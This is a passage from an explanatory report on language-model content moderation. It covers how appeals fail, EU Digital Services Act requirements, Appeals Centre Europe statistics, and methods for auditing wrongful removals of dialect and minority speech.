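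A better test would introduce the moderator in stages. Researchers could recruit 300 established forums and choose at random the month in which each one switches from its existing moderation. Forums that had not yet switched would serve as the comparison group. If the share of comments in a dialect fell from 4.0% to 3.4% in the forums that switched and from 4.0% to 3.8% in those still waiting, the estimated effect would be a fall of 0.4 percentage points. Writing assistants would affect both groups, so they would not explain the difference unless people used them specifically to get past the moderator.

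The researchers would need to measure dialect, vocabulary and opinion separately, since algospeak could enlarge a forum's vocabulary while its range of opinions shrank. Speakers of the dialects should check the dialect labels, and people with different politics should check the opinion labels. To avoid Liu's mistake, the researchers should compare texts of similar length and repeat the analysis with false switching dates. If many false dates produce equally large effects, the effect at the real date is weak evidence that the switch changed the discussion.

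Researchers should also save every submitted post, including those the moderator removes. Comparing the variety of submitted and visible posts would show the direct effect of removals. Changes in what the same people submit would suggest that they are censoring themselves or disguising what they say, and membership records would show who left. Using a second model in some forums would show how much the two models' mistakes overlap. Abuse reports and a survey of minority members would help show whether the moderator had made the forum safer for them.

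Reddit could run most of this test by offering Rules Hub to its established forums in a random order. The test needs established forums because the new forums that received Rules Hub first have no earlier discussion to compare. The analysis should group forums by when Reddit made the offer, whether or not they accepted it, because moderators who accept quickly may already run stricter forums.

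## Do appeals catch the mistakes?

An author who quickly gets a wrongly removed post back has little reason to leave the forum or start writing differently. Appeals could therefore undo much of the harm from a moderator's mistakes, but only for people who use them and win quickly.

### How a wrongful removal survives

The beekeeper whose post about killing a queen bee disappeared has to notice before she can appeal. Platforms usually notify authors of a deletion, but if a platform instead shows the post to fewer people, it looks the same to its author as any other.

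She then has to understand the reason. She might guess from the word "violence" in a notice that the model mistook the queen for a woman. Jasmine Ault of Toronto learned less when Meta shut down her accounts in September 2026. According to *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post that draws on reports by CBC News and The Canadian Press, Meta said only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". A language model can write a much fuller explanation, but the reason it gives may not be why it reached its verdict, so an author could spend the whole appeal disputing the wrong reason.

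Next she has to decide that a post about bees is worth an appeal. Some people expect to lose. Others cannot write well in the form's language, or worry about drawing attention to an account that already has violations.

The reviewer then has to notice what the model missed. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that people appealing to Facebook and Instagram could not explain why they were appealing or supply evidence. In such an appeal, the reviewer would have read the same two sentences as the model, because the beekeeper could not have added that she keeps bees.

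Even a successful appeal can come too late. Facebook removed an artistic nude by a Czech photographer even though the nipples were blurred, as the rules require. The photographer complained in December 2025 to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Dublin, and Facebook restored the picture in March 2026, according to the body's *Transparency Report* (2026). The delay may not have reduced the photograph's value, but restoring an invitation to a march is useless once the march has taken place.

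The losses at each step compound. Suppose 90% of authors learn of a wrongful removal, 70% of those understand it, 30% of those appeal, 60% of those win, and 80% of the winners get the post back while it still matters. Of 1,000 wrongly removed posts, only about 91 would be restored in time, even though most appeals succeed.

### What a reversal rate measures

Reviewers can treat two groups alike and still leave them with very different results. In this example, each group suffers 1,000 wrongful removals and wins 60% of its appeals, but members of Group A appeal four times as often.

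| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share appealed | 20% | 5% |
| Appeals | 200 | 50 |
| Posts restored | 120 | 30 |
| Posts still missing | 880 | 970 |

The platform's records would show no sign of unfairness in its reviews, since both groups have the same reversal rate, and four times as many successful appeals from Group A. A manager might reasonably tell the engineers to work on the model's mistakes about Group A, although the model makes just as many about Group B.

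A reversal rate is not an error rate either, because people who appeal are not a random sample of people who lose posts. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly, and its reviewers are never wrong. If people appeal 20% of the wrong removals but only 2% of the correct ones, the reviewers get 200 good appeals and 180 bad ones, and reverse 53%. If people appeal 20% of both, the reviewers get 200 good appeals and 1,800 bad ones, and reverse 10%. The platform made 1,000 mistakes in both cases. With real reviewers, the rate can also fall because they have become worse at recognising mistakes, which makes the platform look more accurate.

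Appeals can affect later decisions too, if the platform trains its model on the results. The model would get 120 corrected posts from Group A and 30 from Group B, so it would learn more about how Group A talks. If the platform also treated every unreversed removal as a confirmed violation, its training data would include 970 harmless posts from Group B labelled as violations. The classifiers in Sap and colleagues' experiment learned to flag African American English from mislabelled tweets in much the same way. Members of Group B might also conclude that appealing is pointless, and the model would then get even fewer corrections about their speech.

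### Who answers an appeal?

Many complaints about Meta in 2026 are about whether a person or a machine reviews appeals. Camille Hanson, whose English-teaching business lost its accounts in March, appealed and waited a week. Meta then rejected her appeal and told her she could not request another review, according to *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026). More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

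Meta closed Ault's case within minutes and barred her from appealing again. She then paid $14.99 for Meta Verified, a subscription she believed would get her human support, but she reached another chatbot, which also closed her ticket.

In its March announcement, however, Meta said people would keep "a key role" in appeals against disabled accounts. Constantin writes that Meta said AI would handle appeals, but Meta did not say that in the announcement. Nor did it promise that a person would decide each appeal, since people could play a key role by writing a model's instructions and checking some of its answers.

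Neither woman's experience proves that software decided her appeal. An answer within minutes suggests it, but a reviewer who spends half a minute on each case could be almost as quick. Meta also uses an AI assistant for much of its customer support, including explaining removals and tracking appeals, so a user may deal only with chatbots even if a person made the decision. And journalists are more likely to hear about failed appeals than successful ones.

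Some users recover their accounts only after a journalist contacts the platform, but a newspaper is unlikely to take up the removal of a single joke in dialect. Athenia Rodney, who lost her accounts after hackers seized them, sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing helped until the New York Times intervened. In Australia in 2025, Meta disabled the business account of a beautician, Madison Archer, after she posted a video of herself with her daughter. According to SmarterArticles, Meta refused her appeal and restored the account only after ABC News got in touch.

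The Oversight Board can overrule Meta, but it takes only a small number of cases. Its advice on general policy can affect more people. In March 2026, Meta reported that the Board would for the first time review the company's approach to disabling accounts. Meta says it has committed to 80% of the 326 Board recommendations it has answered, but this figure includes some that it has only agreed to assess for feasibility.

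On Reddit, people usually appeal by writing to a forum's volunteer moderators through a shared inbox. The volunteers know the local customs, so moderators of a beekeeping forum, for example, would understand that "queen" means a bee. But the moderator who removed a comment may also answer the appeal, and moderators can mute a member who keeps writing to them. Successful appeals seem to be uncommon. In the logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, at least 85% of comments had only one recorded action, so moderators could have reversed at most 15% of those decisions for any reason.

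### What European law requires

People in the EU have stronger rights. Three articles of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) deal with the points where the beekeeper's appeal could fail.

Article 17 requires platforms to give a statement of reasons for demotions as well as deletions. The platform has to give the facts it relied on and explain why the post breaks the rule, as precisely as it reasonably can. "Doesn't follow our rules" would hardly be enough, but Ault lives in Canada, where the Act does not apply. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Meta still suspends organisations and individuals without giving clear reasons, and that the suspensions often affect queer and progressive accounts.

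Article 20 forbids settling complaints by automated means alone, but it may not guarantee that a person will read each complaint. Verfassungsblog (2024) cites Recital 58, an explanatory passage in the Act, which makes complaint systems "subject to human review" where they use automation. On this reading, people must review the system as a whole but not necessarily each complaint. A model could then write thousands of refusals while a small team monitored the results. But Article 20 itself refers to "decisions", which supports the stricter reading that each decision needs some human involvement.

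A user who prefers the stricter reading may have trouble testing it. EU Law Analysis (2026) notes that the case law has not clarified whether individuals can themselves enforce the Act against platforms, so enforcement depends largely on the European Commission.

On November 30, 2026, the European Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. People who appeal on Facebook or Instagram will get a text box and be able to attach up to three files. This small change to the form could matter a great deal for unusual speech, since the beekeeper could write "I keep bees" and attach a photograph of the hive.

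In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), Martha Dimitratou, the head of Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence and what part automation will play, and to set deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. Her group has recorded more than 700 reports across Europe this year, and she says account holders describe attempts to get redress under the Act as largely unsuccessful. Nobody yet knows whether a text box will change this, since a model could read the explanation and refuse the appeal just as quickly.

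Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body. Eleven bodies are now certified, and all are free to users. Platforms pay the body's costs even when they win. They must take part in good faith but do not have to obey the decision.

This arrangement may weaken a platform's incentive to decide correctly the first time. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes a laboratory game in which Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec recreated the conditions of content moderation. The possibility of an outside ruling made the platform's decisions more accurate. But the ruling was binding, and users had to pay a fee to complain. The platform refunded the fee and paid for the ruling only if it lost, so it saved money by being right. Under the current system, the platform pays even when it was right.

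Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the fee structure now encourages quantity over quality. They work with a group of platforms, which would benefit from fewer disputes, but the game does differ from the law. Charging users even a refundable fee of ten euros would probably discourage people who doubt they will win, and in the earlier example that could deter more appeals from Group B than from Group A.

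### How to read Appeals Centre Europe's figures

Appeals Centre Europe is one of the eleven bodies. It received 43,000 disputes from October 2025 to September 2026 and overturned the platform's decision in 74% of the cases where it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). The previous report's figure was 59%. The Centre initially judged about 19,600 of the disputes eligible and saw the content in nearly 5,000 decisions, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). The 74% is therefore a share of nearly 5,000 cases, only about one for every nine disputes received.

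Many of the other cases end in a default decision. If a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user without having seen it. The report for April 2025 to March 2026 shows how much this matters. (The table's figure for defaults on suspended accounts is what remains after subtracting the other two.)

| Dispute about | Decided by default | Decided after review | Overturned after review |
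|---|---|---|---|
| A removed post | About 1,200 | About 600 | 52% |
| A post left up | About 1,100 | About 2,100 | 63% |
| A suspended account | About 5,000 | Under 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 7,378 | 2,907 | 59% |

Users won 88% of the time if default decisions count as wins. In the Centre's first report, according to RTÉ, users won more than three quarters of decisions. About two thirds of those wins were defaults, which implies that reviewers who saw the content agreed with the platform nearly half the time.

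A default decision is not evidence that the platform made a mistake, so the Centre is right to report the other cases separately. But leaving out the defaults can also mislead. If platforms are more willing to send content when they are confident of winning, the missing cases contain more mistakes than the reviewed ones. If platforms cannot find the content, the two sets may be similar. Google sent two of the more than 850 items the Centre requested in the latest period, so there are almost no reviewed cases to compare for its services.

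The 59% also combines wrongful removals with failures to remove. Nearly three quarters of the reviewed disputes came from people who wanted a platform to take something down, and three campaign groups submitted more than 1,000 of these. The 74% combines the two as well, and includes more than 1,000 decisions about suspected scams that platforms had left up. The 52% is the useful figure for over-enforcement. Reviewers looked at about 600 removed posts and found that about 300 should have stayed up. These posts came from people who had cared enough to complain to a body in Dublin, so the 52% is not the error rate for removals in general.

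The Centre overturned 35 of 77 removals for hate speech, where a reviewer can find that the model or moderator misread a post, but none of 12 for misinformation. These numbers are small, but they fit the distinction between bad enforcement and bad rules. Because the Centre applies the platform's own policies, it can seldom help someone whose opinion those policies forbid.

Outside appeals are also far too few to correct most mistakes. In that year, the Centre overturned 265 removals by Facebook and Instagram after seeing the posts. Meta's published limits would allow it to wrongly remove a million posts a day for every 100 billion posts a quarter. At that rate, it would make 265 mistakes worldwide in under half a minute. The Centre covers only the EU, but that doesn't explain such a large gap.

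Winning does not guarantee that the platform will act, either. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the campaign groups' complaints and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. Decisions took 65 days on average, though the Centre says it has since cut this by two weeks. The Centre does not accept disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation or child sexual abuse material. Rodney's case would have been outside its scope even if she lived in Europe.

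### Could a second model review the first?

The one clear advantage of automated review is speed. An automated check found after about an hour that the No Kings account had been suspended by mistake. Whether a second model would catch a moderation model's misreadings depends on how often the two are wrong about the same posts.

Suppose a model wrongly removes 1,000 posts, every author appeals, and the appeals go to a second model that misjudges 10% of legitimate posts. If its errors are independent of the first model's, it will restore 900 of the posts. If it repeats 90% of the first model's mistakes, it will restore only 100. Both reviewers could be wrong about 10% of ordinary posts, so testing them on such posts would not reveal the difference.

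Two models could plausibly share nine in ten mistakes. Gomez and colleagues compared retrained versions of one classifier and found that they shared nearly that many on a difficult collection of texts. A model from another company would probably share fewer, but both models might handle the same rare dialect poorly. If the second model repeated 20% of the mistakes about common speech and 80% of those about the dialect, 1,000 appeals against mistaken removals from each group would restore 800 posts in common speech and 200 in the dialect, which would help both groups but widen the gap between them.

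A platform might save work by sending an appeal to a person only when the two models disagree. This would catch many careless mistakes, but if both models made the same mistake, the appeal would never reach a person who could recognise it.

Giving the reviewer new information could help more than changing the model. The model that removed the beekeeper's post might reverse its decision after reading "I keep bees" or the name of her group. Dorn and colleagues found a similar effect with slurs. An old model wrongly flagged far fewer posts after it received the author's group identity and some worked examples. People who appeal can lie, so a fair test of a reviewing model has to include real violations with plausible excuses, because a model that accepted every explanation would correct every mistake but also restore all the abuse.

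Human reviewers can repeat mistakes too. Three of Meta's moderators judged the Arabic post about reclaimed slurs to be hate speech before the Oversight Board reversed its removal. Reviewers who see the model's verdict first may also tend to agree with it. A platform could hide the verdict and send the post to someone who knows the dialect or community. That person's opinion would be more independent than that of a second model or a hurried outsider.

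### What people want from an appeal

Even if more appeals succeeded, people might still not trust the process. In a 2020 online experiment, Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios compared several ways of appealing against automated moderation. None made participants see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than participants with no way to appeal did. In their appeals, participants objected to the decision, but also to the use of automation, the system's inconsistency and the purpose of moderating the content. Vaccaro and other colleagues later held workshops with people from communities that had experienced biased moderation. These participants called for better representation, clearer communication and more compassion.

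Users can also be satisfied with an appeals process that doesn't correct mistakes. Meta says most people who gave feedback on its AI support assistant had a positive experience, but a polite chatbot that answers in five seconds could please many people without restoring any wrongly removed posts.

In July 2026, York and McSherry published eight recommendations for the digital rights group EFF. They want users who appeal to be able to provide context and get a prompt decision from a human moderator. They also want companies to use automation to help moderators instead of replacing them, and to disclose when they use it. They want companies to audit it for bias, check outside suppliers in the same way and publish assessments of its effect on human rights. In the last two recommendations, they urge governments not to require automated moderation or dictate platforms' designs to favour particular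 speech.

Having people decide appeals would be expensive, but perhaps less so than you might expect from the scale of these platforms. On the earlier assumptions, Meta removes about ten million posts a day for every 100 billion posted in a quarter. If users appealed against 5% of those removals, reviewers would get 500,000 appeals a day. Deciding them would take about 520 people working eight-hour days if each appeal took half a minute, or about 5,200 if each took five minutes. Half a minute is enough to notice an obvious mistake, but finding out what a phrase means in an unfamiliar dialect could easily take five minutes.

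Even patient human reviewers would never see the 950 wrongful removals that Group B did not appeal. For the people affected, EFF's most useful recommendation is regular audits, which it says should pay particular attention to marginalised communities and languages with little training data.

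## How can an audit find mistakes that nobody appeals?

Platforms have reversed about 50 million, or 30%, of the 165 million moderation decisions that users in the EU appealed to them under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission. These figures don't show how many wrongful removals went unappealed. An audit can find those only by examining posts whose authors never complained.

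### Four methods

The simplest method is to re-review a random sample of all removals, including those nobody appealed. If reviewers recheck 1,000 removed posts and find that 100 were legitimate, precision (the share of removals that were correct) is about 90%, roughly the level Meta reports for Facebook. Moderators who read Rules Hub's logs can do the same for one forum. However, precision is a poor way to compare groups. Suppose two groups each write 10,000 legitimate posts and a model wrongly removes 100 from each. If it also correctly removes 900 posts by the first group and 100 by the second, precision is 90% for the first and 50% for the second, although the false positive rate is 1% for both.

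To measure the false positive rate, an auditor needs a sample of everything people submit, taken before the model removes anything. Human reviewers label the sample, and the auditor counts how many of the legitimate posts the model flagged. The sample must be large because mistakes are rare, and so are some kinds of speech. If one post in 200 is in Singlish, a random sample of 10,000 posts contains only about 50 Singlish posts.

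An auditor can also send the model pairs of posts that differ only in dialect or viewpoint, such as "He is usually working" and "He be working". If the verdicts differ consistently, the wording must be responsible. Outsiders can do this with any model they can query, without access to deleted posts. But the auditor chose the sentences, so the results don't show how many real posts the model removes. Speakers of the dialect should write the pairs, to avoid unnatural sentences like "Our democracys are". Pairs of opinions are harder to match, because two opposing arguments usually differ in more than their conclusions.

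A fixed test suite gives every model the same texts. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built the best-known one for hate speech, *HateCheck*. They interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 3,728 short English texts for 29 tests. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, such as "I hate immigrants", and eleven contain harmless ones that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants".

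The December 2020 version of Perspective judged 76.6% of the texts correctly overall, but its accuracy varied widely between the separate tests. It was right about only 15.6% of the texts that quoted hate speech to denounce it. It flagged all 51 reclaimed uses of the n-word and two forms of the f-slur, but correctly passed 23 of the 30 reclaimed uses of "queer" and "bitch". SiftNinja, another commercial system, passed 86.6% of the harmless texts but caught only 9% of the hateful ones.

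Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. They left out humour because people disagree about when it is hateful, and they dropped texts that their annotators did not largely agree on. Their test suite therefore contains few cases that people find difficult. A newer model may also have been trained on the published texts.

HateCheck's labels may not match a platform's rules either. "I will hurt you" counts as non-hateful because it does not attack a protected group, but most platforms would remove it as a threat, so an auditor would be wrong to count that removal as a false positive. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the suite to ten languages but omits reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents for the English examples. To test posts like the Arabic one that Meta wrongly removed, an auditor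 would have to write new texts.

### An audit step by step

Suppose a platform wants to know whether its model wrongly removes more posts in African American English (AAE) than in other varieties of English. A sound audit could work as follows.

1. Choose the groups and the rules to test before looking at any results. An auditor who makes ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% level has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap even if none exists (1 − 0.95¹⁰).
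2. Draw the sample from all submitted posts, with extra posts from small groups and no more than one post per author. Otherwise, one person who often uses a phrase the model misreads could supply many of the mistakes.
3. Ask at least three members of the speech community to label each post under the written rules. Show them the thread and the forum's name, but hide the model's verdict.
4. Keep every label. Calculate the results once for posts that all the labellers considered legitimate and again for posts that most of them did, and report how many posts they disagreed about.
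5. For each group, divide the number of legitimate posts that the model flagged by the number of legitimate posts in the sample. Compare these false positive rates.
6. Repeat the audit after any change to the model, the prompt or the policy.

The last step matters because an update can change a model's false positive rate considerably, as it did with GPT-3.5 in Kumar and colleagues' test on Reddit comments. A platform that rents a model may not know when the supplier changes it. The platform could run the labelled posts through the model every week, which costs little, and order a new audit if the verdicts change.

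### How many posts does an audit need?

Researchers often plan a study to have 80% power at the 5% level. This means that if the gap between two groups is as large as they suppose, they have an 80% chance of detecting it, and if there is no gap, they have a 5% chance of reporting one anyway. If the two false positive rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of legitimate posts needed from each group is about

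*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

To tell a rate of 2% from one of 4%, the auditor needs 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004, or about 1,140 legitimate posts per group. To tell 0.1% from 0.2%, the auditor needs about 23,500 per group. In both cases the auditor should expect to find about 23 mistakes in one group and 46 in the other, but finding that many takes more posts when mistakes are rarer. Meta says it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of posts, so an audit of Meta would need at least the larger sample.

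If three people each spent half a minute on every one of 23,500 posts, labelling would take almost 600 hours per group. The auditor can avoid most of this work, because every false positive is among the posts the model flagged. Suppose the model flags 500 posts in the sample. The auditor mixes these with 500 random unflagged posts and gives the labellers all 1,000 without saying which are which. The auditor can then use the labels on the unflagged posts to estimate roughly how many of all the unflagged posts are legitimate. Labelling now takes 25 hours. However, the labellers will see far more abuse than in an ordinary feed, which could affect how strictly they judge borderline posts.

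### What a higher threshold costs

An audit can also show what would happen if the platform changed its threshold. In this invented example, people write 10,000 posts. Of these, 300 are abusive and 9,700 are legitimate, including 500 in a dialect.

| Threshold | Legitimate posts removed | Those in the dialect | Abusive posts left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 194 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.70 | 97 | 25 | 105 |
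| 0.90 | 29 | 12 | 180 |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 leaves up 165 more legitimate posts and 120 more abusive ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad the abuse is and whom it hurts. Dialect speakers might be among its main targets, so the change could leave them worse off even though it restores their posts.

The higher threshold also treats the two groups less equally. At 0.50, the model removes 8% of the legitimate dialect posts and 1.7% of the others, a ratio of about five to one. At 0.90, the rates are 2.4% and 0.18%, or about thirteen to one. This happens when a model assigns especially high confidence to its mistakes about a dialect, as the disinformation detectors did in Lucas and colleagues' experiment. A platform could set a higher threshold for dialect posts alone, but it would then have to identify the dialect of every post.

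### Identifying dialects and finding deleted posts

The auditor also has to identify the dialect of each post, at least in the sample. Software can guess it from the words, but its mistakes make differences between dialects look smaller than they are. Suppose the true false positive rates are 4% for one dialect and 2% for another, and a fifth of the posts the software assigns to each dialect belong to the other. The auditor will measure about 3.6% and 2.4%, and will need nearly three times as many posts to detect the difference.

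Guessing who wrote a post also puts the writer's privacy at risk. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025), a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), cites scholars who worry that fixed categories for race, gender or disability can make socially constructed divisions seem natural. An audit of dialect can reduce both problems by labelling the language of a post rather than the identity of its writer, and by deleting the link to the account. This is harder in an audit of reclaimed slurs, because whether a post is legitimate may depend on who wrote it. Such an audit could use volunteers who know its purpose, but the people with the most to fear from exposure may not volunteer.

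A more basic problem for outside researchers is that they cannot see deleted posts. A public feed contains only the posts that the system left up. Volunteers could save copies of their posts before submitting them. Researchers could also publish test posts from their own accounts, but a fair test has to include abuse, which other people would then see. Sending the test posts directly to the same language model avoids this, but the model might behave differently without the platform's prompt, the thread and the older filters that work alongside it.

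### Whose labels count?

Members of a community can disagree about their own language, as they did in the labels behind Chance and Chang's audit of reclaimed slurs. Researchers usually settle such disagreements by taking the majority's label, but this hides the minority's view and makes classifiers look better than they are. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which a toxicity classifier scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.73 when the researchers also counted the labels of people outside the majority.

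Gordon and colleagues propose choosing openly whose labels count. They train a model to predict how each individual annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The person running the system then decides the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men, with a certain number from each racial group. The software repeatedly draws juries of annotators that match this makeup, averages each jury's predicted ratings, and takes the median of these averages.

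Suppose the software predicts that five in six speakers of African American English (AAE) would call a comment harmless, but only two in six other people would. A jury with six members from each group would vote seven to five to keep the comment. If only two of the twelve jurors spoke AAE, the jury would vote about seven to five to remove it. The software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, so a platform could see how much a decision depends on who is judging.

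In a test, 18 moderators of online communities chose juries with 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as juries drawn from the original dataset would have. These juries changed 14% of the classifications. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for every juror.

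The 14% shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts were better. Each juror is also only a prediction of how someone who labelled an old dataset would judge a comment. If only four of those annotators were non-binary, giving them more votes on a jury would not add a fifth person's opinion. The annotators also rated how toxic comments were, not whether they broke a particular forum's rule. Auditors would do better to ask real members of the community about the rule, though jury learning could help them find posts on which members are likely to disagree.

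### What platforms report under European law

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires companies to publish error rates. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) provides a template with fields for accuracy, precision and recall (the share of violations that the system catches). It lists the false positive rate only as an example of a measure that companies may add. Companies should describe how error rates vary between groups, such as demographic categories, "where possible".

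The template calls for these three measures "for automatically removed content", which makes little sense if taken literally. Nobody can calculate recall from removals alone, since it depends on violations that the system missed. For removals alone, accuracy would equal precision.

The first reports to use the template cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected them for the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. If a platform's accuracy, precision and recall all describe the same set of posts, we can use them to calculate its false positive rate, the share of legitimate posts that it wrongly flagged. TikTok, for example, reported accuracy of 91.8%, precision of 97.6% and recall of 93.8%. These figures fit a set of 1,000 posts in which 964 broke a rule. TikTok's systems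 would have caught 904 violations, missed 60 and wrongly flagged 22 of the 36 legitimate posts, a false positive rate of about 60%.

The last two columns of the table show the same calculation for other platforms. Rounding in the published figures makes these results approximate.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
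| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less | Under 0.03% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% | 0.1% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% | 11% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% | 60% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% | 0.6% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% | 0.0003% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible | Impossible |

TikTok certainly does not remove 60% of harmless videos, so it probably tested its systems mainly on content that it or its users had already flagged. Facebook probably used something closer to a sample of all posts, so the two companies' accuracy figures are not comparable. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its systems missed nearly half of all violations, because almost everything on Facebook is legitimate. Snapchat's three figures cannot describe one set of posts, since precision of 94% and recall of 95% would put accuracy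 at about 90% or higher. Snapchat may have averaged the results of several systems.

A platform's figures can also change when it changes how it measures accuracy. TikTok (2025) reported accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, just before the template applied. It probably measured the later figure of 91.8% differently, so the fall may not mean that it made ten times as many mistakes.

None of the overall figures compares dialects, and the comparison of languages is incomplete. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram reported results for all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, so their figures for Belgium, for example, would combine Dutch, French and German.

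### The database, the auditors and the researchers

The eight platforms also sent 630 million statements of reasons to the European Commission's database in those six months. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that the database has to exclude personal data. It also does not contain the posts, so nobody can use it to check whether a removal was correct. Most statements give only a violation of the platform's terms as the reason, according to research cited in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026).

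The database is also unreliable about automation. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their own reports but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as not automated, although it supposedly made them on the day the content appeared. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes similar contradictions in earlier data. The database's overall share of fully automated decisions therefore depends partly on how each company fills in the form. The number of decisions can also be badly wrong. YouTube reported about 30 million actions it took on its own initiative against users' content, but the database had only 170,000.

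An auditor could still use the database to decide where to look. If a platform's removals for violence doubled in the week it changed models, that would be a good reason to draw a sample. The auditor might notice late, though, since X's median delay in submitting a statement was about a month.

Article 37 requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. The auditors check whether a platform complies with the Act, and they can run their own tests, so in principle they could carry out the audit of AAE described above. But the Act does not specifically require them to compare dialects, and a platform can meet its duty to publish an error rate even if it is high. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) reports that audit results are steadily improving but that content moderation and transparency reporting "remain challenging".

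Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives outside researchers two ways to get data, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. They can ask a platform for data that is already public, or apply to a regulator for vetted access to other data. Only vetted access could plausibly include deleted posts. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. Their research must also concern a systemic risk in the EU. A study of whether platforms remove posts in one dialect more often than others should qualify, because the Act counts harm to free expression and non-discrimination among those risks.

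The European Commission adopted the detailed rules for vetted access, the *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), only in July 2025. That December, *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) reported that significant legal, technical and organisational barriers still hindered research. Even researchers who get access will learn little about wrongful removals if the platform has already erased the posts. Regulators could ask platforms to store a small random sample of submitted posts securely for a few months so that auditors can examine them.

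### Would ECNL's recommendations help?

Wisniak recommends that governments require platforms to disclose accuracy rates and assess the effects of language models on human rights, before deployment and while the models are in use. Disclosing accuracy alone would achieve little, as Facebook's 100% figure shows. A better law would require platforms to disclose false positive rates for particular groups and describe the sample. The impact assessments should include these numbers too, since a company could otherwise discuss the danger to minority speech at length without measuring it.

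Wisniak's advice to platforms is more practical: test models on varied groups and culturally specific content, and negotiate performance standards and audit rights with suppliers. Audit rights would be especially useful to a platform that rents its model, because it could insist on hearing about updates and testing them first. Testing across groups conflicts somewhat with her recommendation to collect as little personal data as possible. Small samples of volunteers' posts are a reasonable compromise.

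Wisniak also recommends using several models to avoid depending on one. The effect on legitimate speech would depend on how a platform combines their decisions. Suppose two models each wrongly flag 1% of legitimate posts and make independent mistakes. If the platform removes a post when either model flags it, it will wrongly remove about 2% of legitimate posts. If it requires both to agree, it will wrongly remove only 0.01%, but it will also miss more abuse. If the models share nine in ten of their mistakes, requiring agreement lowers the rate only to 0.9%.

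Her broadest conclusion, that platforms should not rely on language models to decide what speech is permissible, goes further than her evidence supports. Some of her evidence of bias comes from models that classify images of faces, which may behave quite differently from a model that reads posts. She also accepts that language models might do better than existing moderation, which has its own biases and inconsistencies. An audit could help settle whether they do by giving the same posts to the human moderators and comparing their false positive rates with the model's.

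ECNL thinks language models are better used to support moderation, including by finding systematic errors. A model that misreads posts in the same way as the moderator would be bad at judging the moderator's removals, but it could still sort a month's removals into groups of similar posts for people to check. If one group contained 300 posts about killing queens, a beekeeper would soon see that the moderator had mistaken posts about beekeeping for violent speech.
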